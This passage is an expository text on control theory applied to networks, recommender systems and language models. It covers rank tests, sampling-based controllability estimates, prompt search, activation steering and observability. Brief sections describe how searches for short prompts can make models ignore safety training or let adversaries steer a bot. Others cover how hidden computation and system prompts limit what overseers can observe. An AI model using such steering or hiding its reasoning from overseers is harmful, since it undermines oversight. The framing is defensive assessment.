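They found that the number of driver nodes depends mainly on how many links each node has. Sparse networks with very unevenly spread links were the hardest to control, while dense networks with evenly spread links needed only a few driver nodes. Gene regulatory networks were among the hardest, with roughly 80% of their nodes as drivers.

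Müller and Schuppert (2011) objected in *Few Inputs Can Reprogram Biological Networks* that biologists manage with far fewer inputs. Laboratories had already turned adult skin cells into something very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. The two findings are compatible, because the 80% is what it takes to bring a cell into any possible state, including states in which no cell could live, while the biologists only wanted to move it from one naturally stable state to another.

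A more technical objection is that the count depends on memory. If each of the nine copiers' behaviour also carries over from week to week, each at its own rate, every account has an arrow to itself and the count drops from nine levers to one. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that a network generically needs only one lever if every node has such an arrow and can influence every other node through some path, which contradicts the large counts. Most quantities that an operator tracks carry over in this way, including both quantities in the ranking system. But a single lever would have to exploit small differences between the rates, as in the feed with adults and teenagers, so the count of one may be useless in practice.

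In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) measured this gap between theory and practice by simulating random linear networks, typically of 100 nodes, in which one lever satisfied the rank test. For various targets, they calculated the lever movements that required the least energy and checked whether these brought the network to within a millionth of a unit of the target. With few levers the calculation always failed, because rounding errors grew into large misses. The success rate rose abruptly from zero to nearly one when levers acted on around a fifth of the nodes.

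Greater numerical precision would lower that share only slightly. The share may not hold for other systems, since it comes from random networks and a very strict definition of success. The lever movements were also planned in advance, without feedback that might have corrected small errors.

The experiment also showed that the route to a nearby state can be very long. With 15 levers for 100 nodes, paths to targets a hundredth of a unit away averaged about 100,000 units. The ranking system illustrates why. The operator can change supply only through exposure, so to bring supply down faster than it would fall at normal exposure, the operator must first push exposure below normal. Sun and Motter prove that such detours are unavoidable from almost any starting state if some quantities have no lever of their own.

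*Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates and Rocha, 2015) tested whether a wiring diagram is enough to predict what an operator can control when effects are not proportional to causes. It used networks of on–off switches, each following a logical rule, and determined exactly which configurations an operator could reach by flipping chosen switches. In one diagram of three switches, the structural method predicts that the first switch controls everything. This was true under only 8 of the 64 possible sets of rules. Many of the 64 contain links that have no effect, but even among the 20 sets in which every link matters, the prediction was right for only 4.

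The method could identify too few drivers or too many. For a model of cell division in yeast, it identified a single driver, which on average could reach about 2% of the other configurations and 19% of the other stable patterns. For a model of fruit-fly development, it identified sets of four drivers that could reach at most 7% of configurations, although three of those four were enough to move between all the stable patterns. These models have only 12 and 17 variables, because exact counting becomes impractical for large ones, but they are enough to show that an operator cannot work out the number of levers needed from a diagram alone. The diagram is still useful for finding quantities that no chain of arrows connects to any lever, because those cannot be controlled whatever the strengths of the connections.

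### Controlling only the outcome

Output controllability has its own rank test, which keeps only the chosen quantities in each column. For exposure, the columns (1, 0), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.37, 0.42) reduce to 1, 0.5 and 0.37. One outcome requires only one independent column, and the first is nonzero, so the system passes. With three outcomes, the operator would need three independent columns.

Meeting this weaker requirement can take many fewer levers. *Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the number of levers needed for full control overestimates the number needed to control a chosen set of nodes. The paper also proves that one node in a directed tree network can control a set of targets if the path to each has a different length. The operator can then time the signals so that each target gets the right one. A single lever can therefore control every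 member of a chain, but only one of the nine copiers, because they are all one step from the popular account.

The rest of the system may get worse while the outcome looks perfect. Suppose we change the ranking system so that exposure no longer affects supply and supply grows by 10% a week by itself. Exposure starts at zero and supply at 1. The operator can hold exposure at exactly zero by setting the lever to −0.4 times the supply, but as supply grows, the lever must move further below zero. Suppose also that the lever cannot go below −4.

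| Week | Exposure | Supply | Lever needed | Lever used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.6 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| 20 | 0 | 6.7 | −2.69 | −2.69 |
| 24 | 0 | 9.9 | −3.94 | −3.94 |
| 25 | 0 | 10.8 | −4.33 | −4.00 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 17.4 | −8.81 | −4.00 |

In week 25 the required lever setting exceeds its limit. Until then the dashboard shows perfect control, and the only visible sign of trouble is the lever setting itself. An auditor should therefore ask for the history of the levers as well as the outcome. Gilbert also warned that hidden parts that grow can, once large, damage the equipment or trigger effects that the linear equations left out.

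The assessor can find this problem in advance by setting the outcome to its target in the equations and working out how the remaining quantities behave. Control theorists call this behaviour the zero dynamics. In the original ranking system, when exposure is held at zero, supply follows the rule x2 next week = 0.9 x2, so supply shrinks and the lever returns towards zero. Holding exposure at its target is therefore safe in that system, and it also removes the excess of creators.

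Passing the full rank test does not replace this check. If exposure still added 0.3 to supply but creators multiplied by 1.1 a week, the system would be controllable, but holding exposure at zero would let supply grow until the lever reached its limit. The operator would have to push exposure below its goal for a while to bring supply down, which may be hard to defend when the dashboard shows no problem.

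### When effects are not proportional

All these calculations assume that doubling a lever's movement doubles its effect. Real systems have thresholds, limits and irreversible steps. Suppose creators join when exposure rises above normal but never leave when it falls. The operator can then raise supply but cannot lower it, and no straight-line approximation around normal conditions would describe both the rise and the fall in exposure.

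*Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (Hermann and Krener, 1977) replaced the columns B, AB and so on with the directions in which the levers can push the system from its present state, including directions that come from alternating between levers. For example, a car cannot slide sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by alternating steering with moving forwards and backwards. If there are as many independent directions as quantities describing the state, the reachable states fill a solid region around or beside the starting point instead of lying on a thinner surface.

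For a linear system, this test reduces to Kalman's. For a nonlinear one, passing doesn't guarantee that the operator can move the system in every direction, because the starting point may lie on the edge of the reachable region. For example, a quantity that changes at a rate equal to the square of the lever setting passes the test, because the lever can move it along its only dimension. But a square is never negative, so the operator can raise the quantity and never lower it. An assessor of a nonlinear system therefore has to check separately that the operator can undo a move, especially one meant as a temporary correction.

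The usual shortcut is to approximate the equations by linear ones around an operating point. If the system can rest at that point and the approximation passes the rank test, the operator can make small moves in every direction nearby. If the approximation fails the test, the system may still be controllable, since Sun and Motter note that some nonlinear systems are controllable although their linear approximations are not. Large moves can take the system outside the area where the approximation holds. The plan for lowering teenagers' exposure by one unit lowered adults' exposure by 23, and if adults normally see only 20 such items a week, the linear equations give a negative number of items. The assessor should therefore follow the whole planned path and check that the equations still hold at its furthest point. Where nobody can write usable equations, as with a large language model, researchers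 estimate the reachable set by trying inputs.

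## Measuring what prompts and settings can make a learned system do

Anyone who has a large language model's parameters can run its equations, which take a text and compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). But an assessor can't apply the rank test to these equations, because they are far from linear and their state is the whole conversation so far, which grows with every token. Operators also usually care about qualities like politeness, which a person or another model has to judge from the finished text, so no formula connects the prompt or settings to the outcome. Operators who rent a model from a vendor often can't see its parameters.

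Trying every input is also impossible, so an assessor has to work from a sample. Some models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ different ten-token prompts.

A few language models work more like the systems Kalman's equations describe. Each layer of Mamba updates a state at every token using matrices like A and B, although these change with the text. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes a score, derived from control theory, for how much single tokens influence the internal state of such a model. The score doesn't measure the model's answers, so an operator who wants polite ones still has to sample the output.

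### How many samples it takes

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, provide a procedure for this, along with free software. The assessor begins by defining three things:

- a set of starting states to draw from, such as the openings of conversations;
- a set of inputs to draw from, such as the instructions an operator might give;
- a score for the outcome, divided into bins.

The assessor then picks a starting state at random, tries many random inputs from it and notes which bins the outcomes fall into. Those bins are the estimated reachable set for that start. The assessor repeats this for other starts and keeps only the bins reached from every one. The result estimates which outcomes the operator can bring about whatever state the conversation starts in, so it is a sampled version of output controllability.

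Two formulas give the amount of sampling. Let N be the number of bins, p the smallest probability that the assessor cares about, and δ_R the accepted risk of missing a bin at least that probable. Each start then needs m samples, where

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 − p)).

One sample misses a bin of probability p with probability 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. With N such bins, the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m, and choosing m by the formula keeps this below δ_R.

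For the number of starts, let α be the share of starts from which an outcome may be out of reach, ε the error the assessor tolerates in the final list, and δ_C the risk of exceeding that error. The assessor needs k starts, where

k ≥ ln(ε δ_C) / ln(1 − α).

If too few starts can reach a bin, the probability that the bin remains after k comparisons is below (1 − α)^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. Confidence in the whole estimate is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k.

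Suppose a company wants to control how formal its customer-service bot sounds, and divides the formality score into ten bins. It chooses p = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.05. The second formula gives ln(0.0025)/ln(0.9), or 57 starts, rounded up. With δ_R = 0.001, the first gives ln(0.0001)/ln(0.95), or 180 samples for each start. The total is 10,260 runs, and the overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, about 90%. δ_R has to be very small because the risk recurs at every start; with δ_R = 0.05, the guaranteed confidence would be only about 5%.

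Adding bins alone barely increases the number of samples needed, since N appears inside a logarithm. Lowering p increases it much more. Suppose the company sorts answers only into safe and unsafe, but wants to catch outcomes as rare as 1 in 1,000. Even with two bins, each start needs about 7,600 samples, and 57 starts need about 433,000. A bot that holds a million conversations a day would produce a 1-in-1,000 outcome a thousand times a day, and the test could still miss anything rarer.

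Controlling two outcomes together also requires a lower p. Ten levels of formality and ten of length make 100 combinations, which cannot all have a probability above 1%. Setting p to 0.01 raises the number of samples per start from 180 to 1,146.

Cheng and colleagues checked the first formula on a real model by repeating the estimate 200 times for one start. The formula gave 104 as the number of samples needed, but about 40 were enough for 95% confidence. The formula's number is higher because it assumes nothing about how the system works and has to cover the worst case, so another model could need more than 40.

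The final list is certain to include an outcome only if every start can reach it. Cheng and colleagues write that the list leaves out no outcome that enough starts can reach, which is too strong. An outcome that 95% of starts can reach has only about a 5% chance of staying on the list through 57 comparisons, because a single failure removes it. The assessor should therefore also report how many of the 57 starts reached each bin, since an operator may be content with 54.

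### What small models could and could not do

In the main experiment, the software asked three language models, each with three or four billion parameters, for a story of a given formality between 0 and 100%. A separate model scored the story's formality. If the score missed the target, the software sent the language model a standard message giving the target, the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each exchange lasted up to five turns, and the experiment used many different opening lines.

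Without examples in the first request, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, though the range of formality they could reach grew over the conversation. All three tended to produce formal text. When the request included five sample sentences labelled with their formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with examples achieved more than five turns of feedback without them. The opposite was true of SmolLM3-3B, so an operator can't assume that a method of instruction that works on one model will work on another.

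Although the feedback stated both the target and the error, scores often went past the target instead of settling on it. In one conversation the target was 25.65%. Qwen3-4B first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, then one that scored 25.24%, which was close enough. In another the target was 96.31%, and the model's first four attempts all scored between 99.6% and 99.8%. It kept telling the reader to proceed to the designated location, "immediately" or "without delay", and its fifth attempt was identical to its second. The model seemed unable to be slightly less formal, even though the feedback was accurate.

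Control also varied by task. The table shows the share of the requested range that each model could reach from every sampled start when the first request included five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality of a story | Less than 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Odd or even number | Less than 100% | 100% | Less than 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Less than 80% | Less than 80% | 80% |
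| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Qwen3-4B did best on odd and even numbers and worst on word length, where it often produced stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. A good result on one outcome is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another, even for the same model and outcomes that look equally simple.

Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the range of formality the models could produce kept growing with size, while accuracy improved most between the smallest sizes and then levelled off. Without examples to follow, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random guessing. These models are small by current standards, so the figures probably understate what leading models can do, but the trend isn't enough to estimate by how much.

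Cheng and colleagues also prompted image generators to draw between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background, and used another model to count them. The best generator, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. Its counts rose with the number requested (correlation above 0.9), but results varied with the kind of object. Some of the error may come from miscounts by the second model. The generators were even worse at putting an object in a chosen corner, and tended to place it in the centre.

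### Reaching an outcome and getting the one requested

A system can produce every outcome in a range and still not produce the one the operator asks for. For example, a thermostat with scrambled numbers on its dial can reach every temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, but setting it to 20 might give 16. Cheng and colleagues use the term "calibration" for the match between what is requested and what results, and measure it separately from reachability.

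The image generators failed in this way when asked for a given colour saturation. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, could produce the full range from grey to vivid across different requests, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. Someone who measured only the reachable set would have rated both as fully controllable.

An operator can sometimes correct poor calibration easily. If asking for 40% always produces 60%, the operator can write a conversion table and ask for less. The table works only if the same request gives roughly the same result from different starting points. SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on word length varied widely with the opening line, so an operator would need a different table for each conversation.

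A model can also fail the test of control despite being right most of the time. On odd and even numbers, SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but from some starts it could not produce both kinds. An average over all conversations hides this failure, which matters most when the starts that fail have something in common, such as a language or a type of customer.

### What the guarantee covers

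The guarantee applies only to the inputs, starting states and scoring method that the assessor chose. If any of them changes, the assessor has to sample again.

The inputs matter because a poor result may come from the wording of the request. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompt could produce the least and the most formal stories, so the narrow ranges found without examples in the prompt show the limits of one standard request. The assessor should therefore use the instructions that staff will give in practice. The starting text matters too. The formality test used opening lines unrelated to formality, but a customer who has written in slang for ten minutes may shift the bot's style, and a test that begins with neutral greetings won't show this. The guarantee also applies only to the scores, even if the scorer mistakes sarcasm for courtesy.

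Random sampling also measures how a system behaves when nobody is searching for inputs that make it fail. An input with a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn from the assessor's distribution is very unlikely to appear in the test, but someone who searches for it may find it in an afternoon.

### Prompts found by search

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took pairs of a starting text and a target output, and searched for a short prompt that would make a language model produce the target. They call a model k–ε controllable on a set of pairs if, for at least a share 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of k tokens or fewer produces the target.

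Researchers took 5,000 short Wikipedia extracts and used an optimisation program to search for prompts that, placed before an extract, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. With prompts of ten tokens or fewer, the program could do this for the word that came next in Wikipedia at least 97% of the time in all three models tested. For the 75 tokens that a model ranked most likely, the figure was at least 85%. When the targets came from the whole vocabulary, it fell to 46% for Falcon-7b. Yet prompts of four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely words into the most likely.

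These figures are lower limits because a search can miss a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what prompts can do in a single self-attention layer, the component in which tokens influence one another. Part of the layer's output comes from text the operator cannot change. If that part points away from the target by more than k times a certain constant, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The constant depends on the layer's parameters, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token representations. A longer prompt can offset more of the fixed text's effect, but the theorem doesn't cover a model with many layers.

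The experiment used models from 2023, which are now old, and is mainly of historical interest as the first broad measurement of its kind. The 97% doesn't show that an ordinary operator has that much control. The program needed access to the model's parameters and ran a new search for each pair of text and target, while an ordinary operator writes one set of instructions in advance without knowing what users will type after it. The experiment also controlled only one token, but an operator cares about the whole answer, which can still vary widely after a fixed first word.

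The result also reveals a weakness. If a short string can make a model produce almost any output, anyone who can type into the model has a lot of control over it. Other researchers had developed the main search method to find strings that make a model ignore its safety training. From the operator's point of view, users' messages are disturbances, so an assessor should estimate two reachable sets, one for the inputs the operator can set and one for the inputs users can send while the operator's settings stay in place. The operator wants the first to include the whole acceptable set and the second to include nothing outside it.

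Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion mathematically a few months earlier, in *Taming AI Bots*. They treat a meaning as a group of sentences that count as equivalent, and argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning from a suitable prompt, though perhaps with a tiny probability. They then define controllability more strictly, as reaching the chosen meaning almost certainly, and prove that a demanding condition is sufficient for a chatbot to have this property. With the rest of the text held fixed, each choice of one particular token must lead to a different next output, and every output must be obtainable in this way.

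Soatto and colleagues postulate that well-trained models behave roughly like this at the level of meanings instead of exact words. They did not show this for any real chatbot, and they left out step-by-step reasoning. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also notes that the proof needs strong assumptions and that some of the probabilities may be negligible in practice. So the theorem doesn't show that an operator can get any answer. It is useful as a warning, which Soatto and colleagues draw from it, that a skilled adversary could steer the bot as well as its owner can. They suggest that designers change how the model picks its next token so that it turns away before it reaches a forbidden region, much as a robot plans a path around an obstacle.

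### Levers inside the model

An operator with access to the model's parameters can also change its internal state. In activation steering, the operator finds a direction that separates the model's internal activity on texts with some property, such as a formal tone, from its activity on texts without it. The operator then adds a multiple of that direction to the activity at one layer while the model writes. The multiple sets the strength of the steering, so it appears to give the operator a control that can be adjusted numerically.

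Steering is much less dependable than it looks. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 properties on 50 prompts, using many strengths and two methods of finding the steering direction. Another model judged about 1.4 million answers. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer showed the property and still dealt sensibly with the prompt, and they excluded cases in which the answer already had the property without steering.

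Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the method. These averages include strengths that were far too weak or too strong, but the success rate was low at every strength. Success peaked at intermediate strengths, because weak steering didn't produce the property and strong steering made the model incoherent. For example, a request for emojis could produce an endless row of them. The range of useful strengths was wide for some properties and very narrow for others, and it shifted with the property and, to a lesser degree, the prompt. One method needed strengths more than 20 times larger on two of the models than on the third. An operator therefore can't copy a setting from one use to another.

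Surface features such as capital letters and emojis were harder to steer than a persona or a habit of asking questions, though a person would find the surface features easier to control. Because surface features are also the easiest outcomes to score, an assessor who relies on them may underestimate how well other features can be steered.

The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly describes how the model represents the behaviour. Different wordings of the training examples gave different directions but similar overall success, so better examples don't remove the problem. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several families of models, steering success correlates with simple measures of how cleanly the two groups of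 activity separate.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted steering failures by cause. In the most common group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the model's activity on the prompt pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model does not represent the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where small changes had erratic effects, and a further 10% to 35% looked the same as successes on every measure. An operator can therefore predict many failures, but not those in the last group.

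Predicting the effect of steering allows feedback, because an operator could check and adjust the steering strength before the model has finished writing. Fan and colleagues trained a program that uses the model's internal state during the first few tokens of an answer to predict whether the steering will be too weak, right or too strong. On properties it was not trained on, it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its predictions were too inaccurate to rely on for a single answer, but they let the researchers find a nearly optimal strength with a small fraction of the usual computation.

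Training can weaken these levers. Garg, in *A Control-Theoretic Account of Cognitive Effort in Language Models*, treated the model's activity as a state that moves from layer to layer, fitted a linear rule to each step, and used the fit to calculate control energy from the Gramian. The minimum energy needed rose at every stage of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A small push had a large effect in fewer directions, and those directions had changed. A steering direction found before such training may therefore be wrong afterwards, so the operator should measure it again after each update. The energy figures depend on the linear fit and concern pushes to the model's internal activity. They do not show that trained assistants are harder to control with ordinary instructions, and much of that training is meant to make models follow instructions.

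### Users of recommender systems

The users of a ranking system also have controls, such as ratings and feedback buttons, so an assessor can treat each user as an operator who wants to control their own feed. Some recommender systems are simple enough that the assessor can use equations to work out how much control a user has. These systems describe each user and each item by a short list of numbers. To score an item for a user, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. When a user rates something, the user's numbers change, but the items' numbers stay the same until the system is next trained.

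Some items may then be out of reach for every user. If the numbers for film C lie exactly halfway between those for films A and B, C's score is always the average of their scores, so C can never beat both. If the system shows only the film with the highest score, no pattern of ratings will bring up C. Dean, Rich and Recht (2020), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, based an audit on this kind of reasoning for systems that show the top few items, and applied it to a model trained on a well-known set of film ratings. They also related the model's complexity to the effort users must make to control it. A user described by ten numbers needs at least ten independent ratings to move all ten numbers freely, for the same reason that the rank test needs ten independent columns.

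Many systems add some randomness to what they show. For these systems, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, calculated the highest probability of seeing a given item that a user could achieve by changing the ratings they can control. They found that these probabilities can be uneven across users and items, and argued that a system can raise them without becoming less accurate. The calculation assumes that the user knows the model fully and picks the best possible ratings, so it gives an upper limit, and real users will have less control.

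Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) measured how well YouTube's feedback controls prevent unwanted recommendations. Over 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos on YouTube. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a comparison group, none. Mozilla then counted how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

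YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. This is partly fair, because a button could block a channel perfectly and still score badly in Mozilla's test if other channels post similar videos. But a user who wants no more videos of car crashes cares about the topic, and the buttons did little to filter out topics. The figures describe YouTube in 2022, and only a new test could show how well its current buttons work.

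The comparison group is the part of the design most worth copying, because it shows how many unwanted recommendations would have stopped anyway. The operator of the ranking system could test the weight in the same way, by changing it for a random 1% of users and comparing their exposure with everyone else's.

However, the operator would learn almost nothing from such a test about the supply of creators, who respond to exposure across the whole platform. Pushing down by one unit for 1% of users lowers average exposure by 0.01 units and supply a week later by 0.003, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. To measure that effect, the operator would have to change the weight for a whole group of users who have their own creators, such as the speakers of one language, and wait several weeks.

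## Testing whether the measurements reveal what matters

The ranking operator's dashboard shows only exposure, but the rule that removes a surge in two weeks also depends on the supply of creators. Since creators add to exposure a week later, the operator may be able to calculate supply from the exposure readings. Kalman's rank test for measurements shows whether the readings are enough to do so.

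### The rank test for measurements

Suppose that the dashboard shows an exposure of y0 one week and y1 the next, and that the operator set the lever to u in between. The system's first equation is then y1 = 0.5 y0 + 0.4 x2 + u, and its only unknown is supply in the first week:

x2 = (y1 − 0.5 y0 − u) / 0.4

After the 10-unit surge in the running example, exposure was 5.0 in week 1 and 3.7 in week 2, with the lever at zero. The formula gives a week 1 supply of (3.7 − 2.5) / 0.4 = 3.0. The second equation then gives a week 2 supply of 0.3 × 5.0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 4.2. The dashboard still looked reassuring, but an operator who did this calculation would have known that supply was rising.

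For the general test, the assessor writes the measurement as a row C. Here C is (1, 0), since the reading is one times exposure plus zero times supply. If the lever stays at zero, the first reading is C times the starting state, the next is CA times that state, and the one after is CA² times it. If the operator moves the lever, the assessor can subtract its known effect. Each reading therefore gives one equation about the starting state, and the assessor counts how many of the rows C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ are independent. The system is observable if this number, called the rank, equals n, the number of quantities in the state. In the ranking system CA is (0.5, 0.4), which is not a multiple of (1, 0), so the two rows are independent and the system passes.

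Further readings add no new direction because, with the lever at zero, each reading equals 1.4 times the previous one minus 0.33 times the one before that. They are still useful as a check, because a reading that breaks this pattern means that a disturbance has occurred or that the reading or the equations are wrong.

### Errors and disturbances

The test assumes exact readings. If each reading can be off by 0.1, the second reading can add 0.1 to the error in the top of the fraction and the first can add 0.05, for a total of 0.15. Dividing by 0.4 gives an error of up to 0.375 in supply, which the operator could probably tolerate.

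Suppose instead that each unit of supply added only 0.004 units of exposure. The operator would have to divide by 0.004, and the error could reach 37.5. In the original example, supply was only 15.7 after fifteen weeks of growth, so an estimate that far off would be worthless. The system is still formally observable, because the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.004) are independent, but in practice these readings don't give the operator a useful estimate of supply. More readings help only somewhat. If the errors are independent and typically about 0.1, using four readings instead of two cuts the typical error in the starting supply from 0.28 to 0.13 in the original system, and from 28 to 12 in the weakly coupled one.

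Errors in the estimate also affect the lever. The two-week rule, u = −1.4 x1 − 3.1 x2, multiplies estimated supply by 3.1, so in the original system errors of 0.1 in the readings can change the lever setting it gives by up to 1.1 units. The lever can move only one unit in either direction.

Disturbances can cause much larger mistakes, since Kalman's definition leaves them out. Suppose exposure has been normal for weeks when a surge takes the reading from 0 to 10. An operator using the formula would attribute the whole jump to creators and estimate the previous week's supply at 25, when it was really zero. Under the two-week rule, the operator would then set the lever to about −84 instead of −14. An operator who leaves the lever alone for a week can identify the cause from the next reading, because exposure falls to 5 after a surge but would rise to 14 if there had been 25 extra units of supply.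 An operator whose lever moves only one unit would push it all the way down in either case, so the wrong estimate does the most damage when the lever is strong.

### Duality

The two rank tests are the same calculation. The test for measurements becomes the test for levers if the assessor swaps the rows and columns of A and treats the measurement as a lever. By Kalman's duality principle, a system is observable if and only if this transposed system is controllable. On a wiring diagram, transposing reverses every arrow and puts levers where the sensors were.

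In the ranking system, the operator can use the lever to change supply because each unit of exposure adds 0.3 units of supply, and can infer supply from the dashboard because each unit of supply adds 0.4 units of exposure. Either link can exist without the other, so an operator may be able to change a quantity without seeing it, or the reverse.

The warnings about levers also apply to sensors. Almost every linear system with randomly drawn coefficients is observable from a single sensor, but passing this test can mean just as little in practice. Pasqualetti and colleagues' limit on control energy becomes a limit on how accurately an operator can estimate the system's starting values. In the symmetric network of 100 quantities where one lever needed at least 218 million units of energy, an operator with one sensor estimates the worst-measured combination of starting values with a typical error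 at least about 15,000 times that of a single reading, however long the operator watches. With ten sensors, this minimum drops to about 1.1 times the error of a single reading.

### Detectability

If supply had no effect on exposure, the 0.4 in the first equation would be 0, and the exposure readings would contain no information about supply. The operator could still estimate supply by starting from a guess and updating it each week with the second equation, multiplying the estimate by 0.9 and adding 0.3 times the measured exposure. A tenth of the remaining error disappears each week, so the error halves in under seven weeks.

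Control theorists call a system detectable if every part that the measurements don't reveal dies away on its own like this. Detectability is the counterpart of stabilisability, and it fails for the same reason. If the 0.9 were 1.1, the error would grow by 10% a week, from 1 unit to about 4 after fifteen weeks, and nothing on the dashboard would help correct it.

Detectability guarantees only that the operator recovers from a bad first guess. Suppose a rival platform is shrinking, but one extra unit of creators joins it each week without the operator's knowledge. The operator's estimate then ends up 10 units too low. So an assessor who finds a hidden quantity that dies away still needs to ask what might keep adding to it.

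In this version of the system, an operator who cares only about exposure can ignore supply, since it has no effect on exposure. Hidden quantities are dangerous when the outcome the operator cares about differs from what the dashboard measures. For example, the extra creators might fill the platform's search results, which the dashboard doesn't cover.

### Functional observability

Operators seldom need the whole state. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan, Aguirre and Motter, 2022) presents a theory of how to estimate a few chosen quantities in a large network. To apply the test, the assessor takes the rows C, CA and so on, and adds a row for each chosen quantity. If the added rows leave the rank unchanged, the system is functionally observable for those quantities, meaning that the operator can work them out even if the rest of the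 state stays hidden.

In the feed with adults and teenagers, half of each group's excess exposure carries over every week. If the dashboard shows only the total, C is (1, 1) and CA is (0.5, 0.5), so the observability matrix has rank 1. Adding the row for the total, (1, 1), leaves the rank at 1, but adding the row for teenagers, (0, 1), raises it to 2, so the operator can determine the total but not the teenagers' exposure. A total of 10 could be nine units for adults and one for teenagers or the reverse, and the dashboard would show 10, 5 and 2.5 in successive weeks either way.

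If 60% of the teenagers' excess carried over instead, the two cases would produce different readings and the system would pass the test. But to calculate the teenagers' figure, the operator would have to divide by 0.1, the difference between the two rates, so reading errors of 0.1 could make the result wrong by 1.5 units. A separate dashboard figure for teenagers would be far better than calculating one.

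An assessor with only a wiring diagram can do a rough version of the test. According to Montanari and colleagues, the operator can work out all the chosen quantities, for almost any strength of the links, if each quantity carries over from one moment to the next and a chain of arrows leads from it to some sensor. In the networks of cell reactions they analysed, revealing the whole state required sensors on 8% to 16% of all substances, but sensors on about 0.2% of all substances were enough to reveal a random 1% of them. They warn, however, that the smallest set of sensors that passes the test may give poor estimates.

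The same method can expose a false measurement. In a simulated power grid with 118 connection points and sensors on 18 of them, an attacker replaced one sensor's data with data copied from a neighbouring point. The researchers used many different subsets of the sensors to estimate what the reading should be, and the mismatch was clear after about a quarter of a second. They had good equations for the grid, and few operators of learned systems have equations like that for their own systems. But a platform could still compare its exposure figure with an estimate based on viewing times and user complaints.

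Duality is weaker when only some quantities matter. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks*, proved that if a system is functionally observable, its transposed system is output controllable, but that the converse can fail. In the two-group feed, a lever that pushes both groups equally can bring teenagers' exposure to any level, because the operator is allowed to change adults' exposure along the way. But a dashboard that adds both groups equally can't reveal teenagers' exposure, because every reading also includes adults' exposure. An assessor therefore can't skip the test for measurements just because the corresponding test for levers succeeded.

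### Which language models are observable

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025), in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, asked whether someone who reads a language model's output can work out its state. The model computes each new token from a window of the most recent tokens, adds it to the end and drops the oldest one. If only tokens pass from one step to the next, the text in the window is the state. A reader who has seen the model write t tokens then knows the last t entries of the window, and knows the whole state once t reaches the window's length.

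That copying argument is the entire proof, and it works for any deterministic rule that turns the window into the next token. But it shows only that the reader can recover the present state. Observability means being able to recover the starting state, so the reader must also see the text the model started from, or have it repeated in the output. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary Transformers, the design behind most language models, are observable if they work with text tokens and have no hidden instructions.

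They also prove that the result can fail when a model passes lists of numbers, instead of tokens, from one step to the next. Some such models have states that no amount of reading would reveal. This matters in practice because developers are changing the standard design. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the text through some of the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. However, a looped model that still passes only tokens between steps satisfies the conditions of the theorem no matter how much it computes within each step, so a model can be observable in this sense even if almost all of its computation is hidden.

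### Hidden instructions

Many commercial chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the user usually can't see. It stays in place as the conversation grows, so the context window never contains only visible text. If two system prompts lead to the same visible text, the user can't tell which one the chatbot received.

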